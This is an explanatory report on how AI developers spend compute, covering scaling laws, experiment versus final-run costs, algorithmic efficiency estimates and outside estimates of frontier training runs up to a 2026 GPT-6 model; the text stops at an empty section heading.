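# Trends in AI compute spending, model scaling and business adoption

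## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies train models and run them. A model is a program that learns patterns from large amounts of text, images or other data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Once trained, it can answer questions, write software or carry out other tasks. Both training and running models take place in data centres full of specialised chips. The few companies that train models at or near the highest current capability, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers. They sell access to the public and to other businesses, which use the models for work ranging from drafting letters to running a call centre.

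Observers disagree about what kind of activity AI is. Some describe it as an industry in the ordinary sense, with heavy equipment, large-scale production and a mass market. Air Street Press, the publishing arm of an investment firm, wrote of Stargate, a $500 billion plan for American data centres, "The industrial era of AI begins." In *State of AI Report 2026*, the firm's founder, Benaich (2026), says running trained models is becoming a vast business.

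Others see a field of trials, prototypes and novelties. Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of the AI developer Safe Superintelligence, told Dwarkesh Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that AI was "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He later clarified that scaling will keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" will still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). On the customer side, Nanu (2026) complains in an opinion article, *Are you still piloting?*, about AI projects that never reach production. A 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, whose findings Revenue Hub reprinted, found that most companies were experimenting or piloting.

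Very little of this is contradiction. Sutskever is talking about where the next advance will come from, Benaich about sales, Nanu about what happens inside the firms that buy. Sutskever's "big computers" even concede the industrial scale of the research he has in mind. The dispute becomes tractable once it is split into four claims, each of which evidence could show to be false:

1. Most compute, meaning the computing work that AI chips do, goes to the final training runs of large models.
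2. Most compute goes to industrial-scale work of some kind, developers' own experiments included.
3. Serving customers has overtaken the development of models as a use of compute.
4. Businesses that use AI have mostly moved from pilots to scaled use.

"Industrial-scale" here describes planned, budgeted work that runs repeatedly on large fleets of chips, whether it yields a product or only a measurement. The claim about industrial scale would be false if most chip time went to small one-off trials. It could still be true if the claim about final runs is false, because a developer might use most of its chip time for experiments and run them on an industrial scale.

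"Most" also has to be defined as a share of a specific total. If serving takes more compute than development does, final training runs cannot take more than half of all compute, but they could still take more than half of development compute in the same year. The claim about businesses is separate, because serving could grow as consumers chat more, or as a few software companies run coding tools all day, while the typical firm is still working out how to use its licences.

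### One model, from small tests to paying customers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses *compute* to mean chips together with the software and infrastructure around them, and notes that others use it for the chips alone or for their speed. Here it means the amount of computation done, measured in operations, chip-hours or money. A *FLOP*, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication of the kind of number that computers use for decimals. FLOP counts the amount of computation, and its speed is given in FLOP per second. A *token* is the piece of text, often a word or part of one, that a language model reads or writes at one step. A *parameter* is a number inside the model that training sets.

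A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more, and a wrong choice wastes money. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta approached this choice for Llama 3. Meta's researchers trained small models at compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP. At each budget, they varied the model's size, fitted a curve to the resulting errors, and took the curve's lowest point as the best size. They then fitted a formula through those best points. This formula is a *scaling law*, which predicts a model's error or best design from size, data and compute. For the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Meta planned to use, it predicted that the best design was a model with 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens of text.

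As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token. For 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, that comes to 4.0 × 10²⁵ operations, close to the planned budget. The final run was to use about 3,800 times as much compute as the largest test.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, says people often call such preparatory runs "derisking runs". The *final training run* produces the version a company releases. It includes pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and post-training, in which the developer trains it to follow instructions and solve problems.

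In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) describe a "popular picture" in which AI companies divide their compute between training and inference, and argue that training includes much more than final runs. Developers also test ideas at various scales, generate synthetic data (text that one model writes for another to learn from) and train models they never release. *Development compute* is all the compute used to create models, including final runs; Epoch AI calls it R&D compute. *Experiment compute* is development compute minus the final runs of released models, so it includes synthetic data generation and unreleased models as well as tests. Some of these tests aim to improve *algorithmic efficiency*, which means reaching the same performance with less compute.

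To turn operations into money, Denain and Wu use a short formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second of the chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

*Utilisation* is the share of a chip's peak speed that the work achieves. It is never close to 100 percent, because chips sit idle while data arrives, other chips finish their work or engineers fix faults. If a chip with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the figure Denain and Wu use, rents for $2 an hour and runs at 35 percent utilisation, a final run of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 30 million chip-hours and costs about $61 million, while a test of 10²² FLOP costs about $16,000. At 15 percent utilisation, the same final run costs about $142 million. These figures are illustrations, not Meta's actual costs, but they show that the same number of operations can cost very different amounts.

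*Inference* is running a trained model to produce output. It takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, compared with about six in training, where the other four go into working out how to correct the model. Inference therefore takes as many operations in total as training once the model has processed about three times as many tokens in use as it did in training. For the model that Meta planned, that is about 50 trillion tokens.

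AI developers use some inference internally, to write synthetic data, help their researchers and produce the attempts that they grade and train on in post-training. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a projection of how leading developers will use their chips, separates internal from external deployment for this reason. *Serving compute* is only the external part, so a rising share of inference in a company's chip time would not be enough to prove the claim that serving has overtaken development.

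*Capital spending* is what a company spends on long-lived assets, such as data centres and the chips in them, that provide compute for several years. As Epoch AI points out, OpenAI owned no significant amount of AI compute in 2024 and rented what it used from cloud companies, so its compute costs for that year were rental bills rather than the price of data centres. The chips were assets in the cloud companies' accounts, and renting them was a yearly expense in OpenAI's, so adding the two figures counts the chips twice. Because chips differ in power, analysts often state a fleet's capacity in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it.

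Income figures can also mislead when they are given as a *run rate*, which is recent revenue multiplied up to a yearly figure. A company that took in $1 billion last month has a run rate of $12 billion, even if it booked only $5 billion over the past twelve months. In a fast-growing business, the run rate is always higher than the past year's revenue.

### Two meanings of "experiment"

Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "experiment". Developers use the word for a research run in which they train some models, change something and measure the difference, while companies that buy AI use it for a trial of a tool on their own work.

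Research runs vary enormously in cost. Benaich describes an example from the low end, a system by the researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an AI agent edits training code and tests the changes overnight in five-minute experiments on a single chip. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) took more than 450 runs and an estimated 3,000 chip-hours, or $4,500 to $9,000 at the $1.50 to $3.00 an hour that Denain and Wu assume. The paper used only models of at most one billion parameters because fitting a formula with several variables takes many data points, and a single large run supplies few of them.

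For *Predictable Scale* (2025), a team from the Chinese developer StepFun, Fudan University and the company Megvii trained 3,700 language models from scratch to find the best learning rate and batch size. The learning rate is how far each correction moves the parameters, and the batch size is how much data the model sees between corrections. The training used nearly a million chip-hours and about 100 trillion tokens, six times the text that Meta planned for Llama 3. At the same prices, it cost between $1.5 million and $3 million. This was clearly an experiment, but it was too systematic to call tinkering, because the team worked through a grid of settings. A large developer can run such sweeps routinely.

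In business, scaling refers to a phase of AI adoption. *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's latest survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), sorts organisations that use AI into three phases: experimenting, piloting and scaling. A *pilot* is a limited trial before routine use. A consultancy's article on Mondaq, *Your AI Pilot Was Designed to Succeed*, lists what usually makes a pilot easier than routine use: volunteers who want the tool to work, hand-picked data, no security review and nobody responsible for support. *Scaled use* means routine use across a business or a whole function of it, such as customer service. McKinsey's 2025 text defined scaling more loosely, as "expanding the deployment and adoption of the technology", which could include a company where most staff have never opened the tool.

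One of the consultancy's own success stories shows how hard it is to distinguish piloting from scaling. A franchise company with more than 2,300 locations put an AI voice agent into its call centre and had five locations live in under eight weeks. The agent was past the demonstration stage, because it was answering real customers around the clock, but it covered only about one location in 460. A survey respondent at that company could truthfully have ticked either "piloting" or "scaling". The answer may also differ from tool to tool. A firm can have given every employee a chatbot while only one department is testing agents, which carry out several steps of a task on their own.

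The two meanings can classify the same work differently. When a bank tries out a chatbot, the developer that supplies the model records the work as serving. Many business pilots would therefore support the claim that serving has overtaken development, but count against the claim that businesses have moved on to scaled use.

### What to count

Suppose an AI sector has ten firms, all renting the same chip at the same price. Nine small firms each spend $1 million and train ten trial models. The tenth firm spends $51 million on nine trial models and $40 million on one final training run. Trial work runs the chips at 10 percent of their peak speed because of failed jobs and waiting, while the final run reaches 40 percent. A dollar spent on the final run therefore buys four times as many operations as a dollar spent on trial work.

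| Unit of count | Whole sector | Final training run | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models trained | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| Firms | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Money | $100 million | $40 million | 40% |
| Operations (relative units) | 220 | 160 | 73% |

A count of models or firms shows mostly experimenters. Measured in operations, the sector is mostly one giant final run, but that run accounts for less than half of the spending. The result is different again for the claim about industrial scale, because the large firm's experiments and final run together account for $91 million of the $100 million. The fourfold gap in utilisation is invented, but Denain and Wu warn that real companies' experiments also tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do.

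The choice of whose compute to count matters as much. Epoch AI argues that most of the world's AI compute is probably used for something other than frontier AI, so a ratio from one developer's accounts may not hold for the sector. The results of business surveys similarly depend on whether they count firms, which gives a bank and a corner shop equal weight, or employees, which gives the bank much more.

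The evidence on developers and their suppliers comes from scaling experiments, databases of models, company accounts, and figures for capital spending and chips. Usage and revenue records show what customers buy, while official surveys, consultancy surveys and field studies provide evidence from inside the businesses that use AI. Experts draw on all of these sources in their arguments and forecasts, but often disagree about which unit matters.

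## Scaling experiments: what more compute buys

Meta planned Llama 3 by fitting a curve to small test runs and extending it to a far larger compute budget. This method is only a few years old. Researchers check such a curve by training one large model and comparing its error with the prediction.

The error is usually measured as the *loss*, which is higher when a model gives a lower probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss never reaches zero, because even a perfect model could not know how every sentence will continue. A scaling law therefore expresses the loss as the sum of a constant, called the irreducible loss, and a term that shrinks as compute grows.

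### Kaplan's law and Chinchilla

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published early and influential scaling laws, and advised developers to put most of any extra compute into a bigger model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) restates this advice as two formulas, in which the best number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.73 and the best number of tokens as compute to the power 0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer following these formulas would train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text.

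Two years later, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Rae and colleagues (2022) concluded instead that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate. They had trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. To test their conclusion, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, but gave it a quarter of the parameters and four times as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, where it scored 67.5 percent, more than 7 points higher.

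Training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. For the same compute, Kaplan's formulas give a model of about 800 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens, or one token for every seven parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the mistake to fitting the formulas to the early part of training runs, before the models had settled. Gundlach and colleagues cite later work that attributes it to small test models, an incomplete count of parameters and a badly chosen warm-up period at the start of training. The Kaplan and Chinchilla recipes perform about equally well in the range that Kaplan's team tested, so the original data did not reveal the problem. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that by 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the older recipe needs 3.7 times as much compute for the same result.

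Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss itself, with N for parameters and D for tokens:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

If a developer always picks the best N and D, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss above the floor by about 30 percent, and halving it takes about 90 times as much compute. These returns are poor but predictable, and predictability matters a great deal to a company deciding whether to commit hundreds of millions of dollars to one training run. The formula predicts only loss, not how much a given drop in loss helps a lawyer or a programmer.

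### A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This work led to a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. At six operations per parameter per token, training a model with N parameters on 20N tokens takes 120N² operations. With 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the rule gives a model of about 2 trillion parameters trained on about 41 trillion tokens.

Current practice departs from the Chinchilla rule, which minimises loss for a fixed training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. Developers therefore "overtrain" smaller models on more text. Meta's own fit for Llama 3 already came to 41 tokens per parameter, and Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment by Patel and Han from September 2026, puts frontier models at up to 100 times the Chinchilla ratio. Many models are now also mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters,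 and only those parameters count in the formula. Part of the budget also goes to post-training, which the Chinchilla experiments did not cover.

The same budget of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP can produce very different models. The losses below come from Hoffmann's formula.

| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0 trillion | 41 trillion | 1.780 |
| 178 | 0.68 trillion | 122 trillion | 1.775 |
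| 2,000 | 0.20 trillion | 408 trillion | 1.781 |

On these numbers, overtraining a hundredfold barely raises the loss and cuts the compute needed to produce each token by a factor of ten. Over 100 trillion tokens of use, the smaller model saves about 3.7 × 10²⁶ operations, nearly three quarters of the compute used to train it. A developer that expects heavy use therefore has good reason to overtrain, provided it can find or generate 408 trillion tokens of useful training data.

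The table's middle row is the formula's own optimum, yet it is far from 20 tokens per parameter. Even at Chinchilla's budget, the formula gives about 90. The rule of 20 and the formula disagree by a factor that grows with scale, although both come from the same study, which estimated the best split in three ways. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reconstructed part of the original data and disputed the confidence intervals reported by Hoffmann and colleagues. According to Gundlach and colleagues, its refit put the loss floor at 1.8 instead of 1.69, and 1.8 is higher than every loss in the table. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP uses about 850 times as much compute as Chinchilla, so small errors in the constants have a large effect on the result. This is one reason developers fit new curves to their own data and model design before a big run instead of relying on published ones.

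### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Pre-training has the longest record of scaling experiments, but much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning (RL). In the form of RL discussed here, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL compute for its reasoning model o3 as for its predecessor, o1. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues used more than 400,000 chip-hours to test whether RL also follows a predictable scaling curve.

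Most of their runs trained a model of 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 problems and, every 100 training steps, had the model try each of them 16 times. The share of correct attempts, or pass rate, followed an S-shaped curve:

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)

Here C is the compute used so far, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling that the run approaches. M is the compute at which the model reaches half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B = 2, close to the value the team reports for its final recipe, a model reaches 80 percent of its possible gain at twice M and 94 percent at four times M, after which more of the same training adds very little.

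The team began with runs of about 4,000 chip-hours that each changed one design choice. It combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reversed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 chip-hours, using the first half of each run to predict the second. Finally, it ran ScaleRL for 100,000 chip-hours, and the results from the second half were close to the forecast made from the first.

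Some design choices changed a training run's performance ceiling, while others affected only how fast the run approached it. In early tests, using higher numerical precision in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, well outside the 0.02 margin the team estimated from three identical runs. In the finished recipe, the same change made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model but helped a larger one. Several methods that led at small compute budgets fell behind at large ones. A larger mixture-of-experts model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of its RL compute.

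These forecasts extrapolate much less far than those for pre-training. They extend to twice the compute covered by the data, whereas Meta's law for Llama 3 extended to about 3,800 times the compute of its largest test. They also predict the rest of a run already under way, on held-out problems of the same kind. Khatri and colleagues leave to future work laws that span different model sizes and amounts of pre-training, so a developer cannot yet use their curve to plan a much bigger model, as Meta did for Llama 3.

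The benefit of extra compute at the time of use is harder to quantify. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and more steps usually mean better answers. On developers' published charts, accuracy tends to rise in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the number of tokens by the same factor. In a controlled comparison, Khatri and colleagues raised the length limit during RL from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens. The model learned more slowly at first, but its performance reached a higher ceiling.

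*The least understood driver of AI progress* (Ho, 2026) cites an estimate that early reasoning models brought roughly the same benefit as ten times more training compute on tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* compares this gain to that from the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, at least on some benchmarks. But the tenfold figure counts only training compute. Reasoning models generate extra tokens for every question, so higher serving compute offsets part of the saving in development.

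### Why tests become expensive

The best method at a small compute budget is sometimes not the best at a large one. A developer therefore has to test promising ideas at roughly the scale where it means to use them, which makes research more expensive.

For a final run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a test at 1 percent of full size takes 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a hundred such tests take as much compute as the final run. At the illustrative figures used earlier, $2 per chip-hour and 35 percent utilisation, the final run costs about $800 million and each test about $8 million. If the tests reach only 15 percent utilisation, the hundred together cost $1.9 billion. Each test is still a large training run, with more than eight times the compute of Chinchilla. At 20 tokens per parameter, the test model has 204 billion parameters, a tenth as many as the full model, and trains on a tenth as much text.

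If the final run costs $800 million, a test at 0.01 percent of full size costs about $80,000, and a thousand such tests use a tenth of the final run's compute. A developer's spending on experiments therefore depends more on how large a model it needs to test before it trusts the result than on how many ideas it tries.

The RL study is a modest-scale example of this, since its 100,000-hour run accounted for at most a quarter of the total. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Ho (2026) writes that most compute spending at AI developers goes to experiments because they need to test whether algorithms scale. The arithmetic shows that final runs can easily take less than half of the compute, even at a company whose whole strategy is to build larger models, but the actual share spent on experiments has to come from company accounts.

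### How much compute better methods save

Developers pay for these tests largely to find methods that need less compute. An early measurement, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), found that matching the accuracy of a well-known 2012 image classification system took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. According to the paper, this figure may be far too low because it leaves out the work that first made a capability possible.

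Language models are harder to compare over time, because tests wear out: old ones become too easy, and early models score nothing on new ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale by using the models that had taken several of the same tests. They then described each model's capability with a simple line:

capability = k × log(training FLOP) + b

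The slope k measures how much capability improves with extra compute when the recipe is fixed, and b measures the quality of the recipe. A comparison of models of different sizes within three of Meta's model families, each built with one recipe, gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives about six, which means a developer could reach the same capability a year later with about a sixth of the compute.

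The estimate of six times a year is fragile because each family had only four models and the result depends on which family supplies the slope. The central estimate is five times a year with the first Llama family, four with Llama 2 and 20 with Llama 3.1, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. In a later review of the field, Ho found estimates from 1.1 to 300 times a year and gave a personal best guess of ten, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. Similar central estimates may not corroborate each other. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three estimates of about three or four times a year measure different things, two of them the cost of training and one the cost of running a model.

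Ho and colleagues also assume that k stays the same as methods improve, which means a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. They say they lack the data to test this. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier statistical study, allowed for changes in the scaling law's exponents and reported that their effect was negligible.

Gundlach and colleagues took a modern Transformer and replaced its newer components one at a time with older ones, a procedure called ablation. Most of the newer components individually reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Compared with an LSTM, the kind of network that dominated language modelling before the Transformer, all the tested changes together reduced compute by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7. The improvements overlap, so combining the gains claimed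 in separate papers exaggerates progress.

They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of small sizes. The Transformer's loss fell faster as compute grew. To reach a fairly high loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. To reach a lower loss, which takes bigger models, it needed 29 times as much. A Transformer stripped of its post-2017 improvements scaled almost exactly like a modern one, so only the change of architecture became more valuable with size.

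Extrapolating the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical amount of training compute for notable models in 2023, gives a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times. The move from LSTM to Transformer accounts for a factor of 352, and the move from Kaplan's scaling recipe to Hoffmann's for a factor of 3.7. Together they make up 88 percent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. By this estimate, most of a decade's measured progress in pre-training efficiency came from two changes whose benefits grew with the amount of compute used.

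This is a lot to infer from small experiments. The final runs took three days on eight chips, and none of the models had more than 29 million parameters. Ho calls an earlier version's extrapolation across five orders of magnitude heroic. In its own sensitivity analysis, the team varied the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction, holding the measured loss fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, and the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The finding that the Transformer gains with scale is much more secure than the total of 3,360.

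Better data is the main rival explanation, and Gundlach and colleagues did not test it. Dwarkesh Podcast did, by pairing model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better recipes cut it by 3.7. These gains also overlap. Their combined saving was 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, whereas multiplying the two separate gains gives 44. Patel and Han caution that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which can absorb poorer text. They also caution that much work on model design served to keep large runs from breaking down, a benefit that hardly shows up in small-scale tests.

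### Can scale and ideas be separated?

The usual way to account for AI progress is to multiply a contribution from compute by a contribution from ideas. This works if an idea saves the same proportion of compute at every compute budget, but if that proportion grows with the budget, the idea's contribution has no single value.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) quantifies how much efficiency gains depended on growth in compute. It uses the earlier version of Gundlach's paper, which MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* also summarises. With the historical growth in compute, methods became 21,400 times more efficient between 2017 and 2025. They would have become only 155 times more efficient if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Most of the difference required both the Transformer and the extra compute.

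The choice of baseline matters just as much. In Gundlach and colleagues' series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, efficiency rises by about 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM but not at all relative to an ordinary Transformer. It stays flat relative to the Transformer because the team assumes that mixing experts saves a constant factor of two. Forethought doubts that constant and cites two studies that put the saving at 7 and 20 times and found that it grows with compute. Forethought suspects a similar dependence on scale for RL but finds no experiment that settles the question.

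Sutskever contrasts an age of scaling with an age of research, but if a new method shows its value only at scale, research needs scale too. A developer with a small budget may then discard a good idea because it looks mediocre in a small test. How often this happens is in dispute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* says that DeepSeek's most important innovations work best at scale, and concludes that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. A critic who replied to it on the forum LessWrong called this conclusion false, saying that the three largest advances on Epoch AI's list had all started at tiny scale.

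An idea can start on a handful of chips and still need an expensive trial before a developer uses it in a large run. The critic accepts that the versions in use today probably relied on bigger experiments, but suggests that small ones, combined with careful scaling analysis, might have led to them as well. The size of the tests a developer needs determines how many it can afford. A tenth of the cost of its final run would cover a thousand tests at 0.01 percent of full size, but only ten at 1 percent.

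## Databases of models: how training runs have grown

AI developers keep most of their tests private, but outsiders can track the models they release. Epoch AI keeps a database of more than 3,700 models, the oldest from 1950, and tries to record how much compute was used to train each one. It has to estimate this figure for many of the largest models because their developers do not publish it. Measurements of how training runs have grown, which are among the most quoted trends in AI, are based largely on these estimates.

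### Sizing a training run from outside

*Estimation*, Epoch AI's manual for the database, recommends counting operations where possible, using the rule of six operations per parameter per token. Meta published the numbers needed to apply this rule to Llama 3.1, and it gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest version, which has 405 billion parameters.

OpenAI published neither parameters nor tokens for GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. For such models Epoch AI turns to the hardware:

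training FLOP = number of chips × seconds of training × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data suggests that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a peak speed of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and Epoch AI says large runs typically achieve 30 to 50 percent of peak. Multiplying these figures gives between 1.8 and 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the whole run. Epoch AI's own estimate is 2.1 × 10²⁵.

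That range is narrow only if the leak is right. Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals extend by a factor of 3 in either direction for "confident" estimates, 10 for "likely" ones and about 31 for "speculative" ones. The manual gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate because the hardware details are second-hand. Taken literally, this puts GPT-4 between 7 × 10²³ and 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the top of that interval is higher than the estimate for Grok 4, which was released more than two years later. In a separate list of large models, Epoch AI rates the same figure less pessimistically, as "low-precision", and reserves "speculative" for cases such as Claude Opus 4.

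When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its test scores. It takes models whose training compute it knows, fits a curve of score against compute for each test, and finds the compute that would match the new model's scores. To check the method, Epoch AI tested it on models with known compute, leaving each one out of the fit in turn. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The largest error in its results was for DeepSeek-V2, which it estimated at 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP; the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI does not apply the method to reasoning models, whose scores also depend on how much compute they use while answering, so it gives no figure for OpenAI's o1 and o3.

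Estimates of a model's training compute can differ widely depending on whether they are based on hardware or test scores. In its list of models, Epoch AI uses test scores to estimate that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, took 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. In its work on OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimates that the final run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At 35 percent utilisation, the low ends of both ranges give 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the high ends give 4.9 × 10²⁶, or 1.7 to 8 times the estimate from scores. The hardware estimate is probably better, because GPT-4.5 disappointed many people who tried it, and an estimate from scores will be too low for a model that scores badly for the compute used to train it.

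### From GPT-4 to Grok 4

The largest runs with reasonably well-supported estimates in 2025 belonged to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

| Model | Released | Estimated training FLOP | Growth per year since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | – |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 5.0 times |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | 3.9 times |

Grok 4 used about 24 times as much compute as GPT-4 and came out 2.33 years later, which works out to growth of about 3.9 times a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, gives a higher rate of 5 times a year for frontier language models since 2020. Epoch AI's summary of its findings gives a 90 percent interval of 4 to 6 times a year.

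The difference between the growth rate from GPT-4 to Grok 4, 3.9 times a year, and Epoch AI's rate of 5 is mostly due to where the calculation stops. Grok 3 came out five months before Grok 4 with nearly the same compute, so stopping there gives the same rate as Epoch AI's. The starting point matters even more. If the estimate of GPT-4's compute is wrong by up to a factor of three in either direction, the growth rate to Grok 4 could be anywhere from 2.4 to 6.2 times a year. Epoch AI fits its trend to many models over a longer period, so an error in any one estimate affects it much less.

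The growth rate of 5 times a year also agrees with Epoch AI's figures for training costs and chip performance. Training costs have grown 3.5 times a year, and since 2023 a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2. Most of the growth in training runs therefore comes from companies spending more, and the rest from better chips.

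### GPT-5 and the models of 2026

Each whole-number generation of GPT before GPT-5 used about 100 times as much training compute as the previous one. GPT-5, released in August 2025, did not continue this trend. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 probably used less than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, although it was better at useful tasks such as coding and search.

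Changes in post-training explain this. Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. The methods that produced reasoning models then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute, and far cheaper. Epoch AI gives an illustrative example of the roughly tenfold saving, in which a developer that would once have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

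OpenAI could in principle have made an even better model by applying the new methods to one as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time, the post-training data and the compute for the necessary experiments. Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and many people had expected a GPT-5 since 2023. Chips were also in short supply. Transformer estimates that a GPT-5 on the old trend would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP to train. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that such a run would need at least 200,000 chips. OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025. Using around half of them for three months "would be pretty irresponsible", he said, because OpenAI also needed them for customers and experiments.

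Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably used more total compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, even though its final training run was smaller.

GPT-5 was also less of an outlier than a comparison with earlier GPT models suggests. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI, while the largest runs were growing fivefold every year. The largest models were often not the best. Transformer notes that reviewers did not judge Grok 4 markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. The fivefold trend describes the runs that used the most compute, and for a while it was a poor guide to how much compute a competitive model needed.

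Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1 percent of pre-training compute would match it within eight months, and any further increase would add substantially to total training compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would need much more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5.

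OpenAI's account of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, supports the prediction. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company said that Astra came from its largest training run yet, on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* identifies the hardware as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation. The article refers to 100,000 server racks, which would mean 72 times as many chips, but it also quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, giving the figure in chips.

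This is not enough to estimate Astra's training compute properly. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, says OpenAI has not disclosed Astra's size, and neither news report gives the length of the training run. Epoch AI's dashboard has no figure for any 2026 model, and the ten publications listed in its *Our latest work* up to 3 December 2026 include no training-compute estimate.

Astra's compute can still be roughly estimated by assuming that OpenAI used 100,000 Blackwell chips, each with a peak of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, for as long as Epoch AI thinks the GPT-4.5 run lasted. At 30 to 50 percent utilisation, Astra would have used between 6 × 10²⁶ and 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than any earlier model with a public estimate. Growth of 5 times a year from Grok 4 would have produced a run of about 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then. Astra could have reached that too if it was trained in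 a less precise number format, which would double the chips' peak speed, because Epoch AI counts operations without adjusting for precision. Training runs therefore quite likely resumed their growth in 2026, but nobody outside the companies can say whether they returned to the old trend.

### Three million models and a few giant runs

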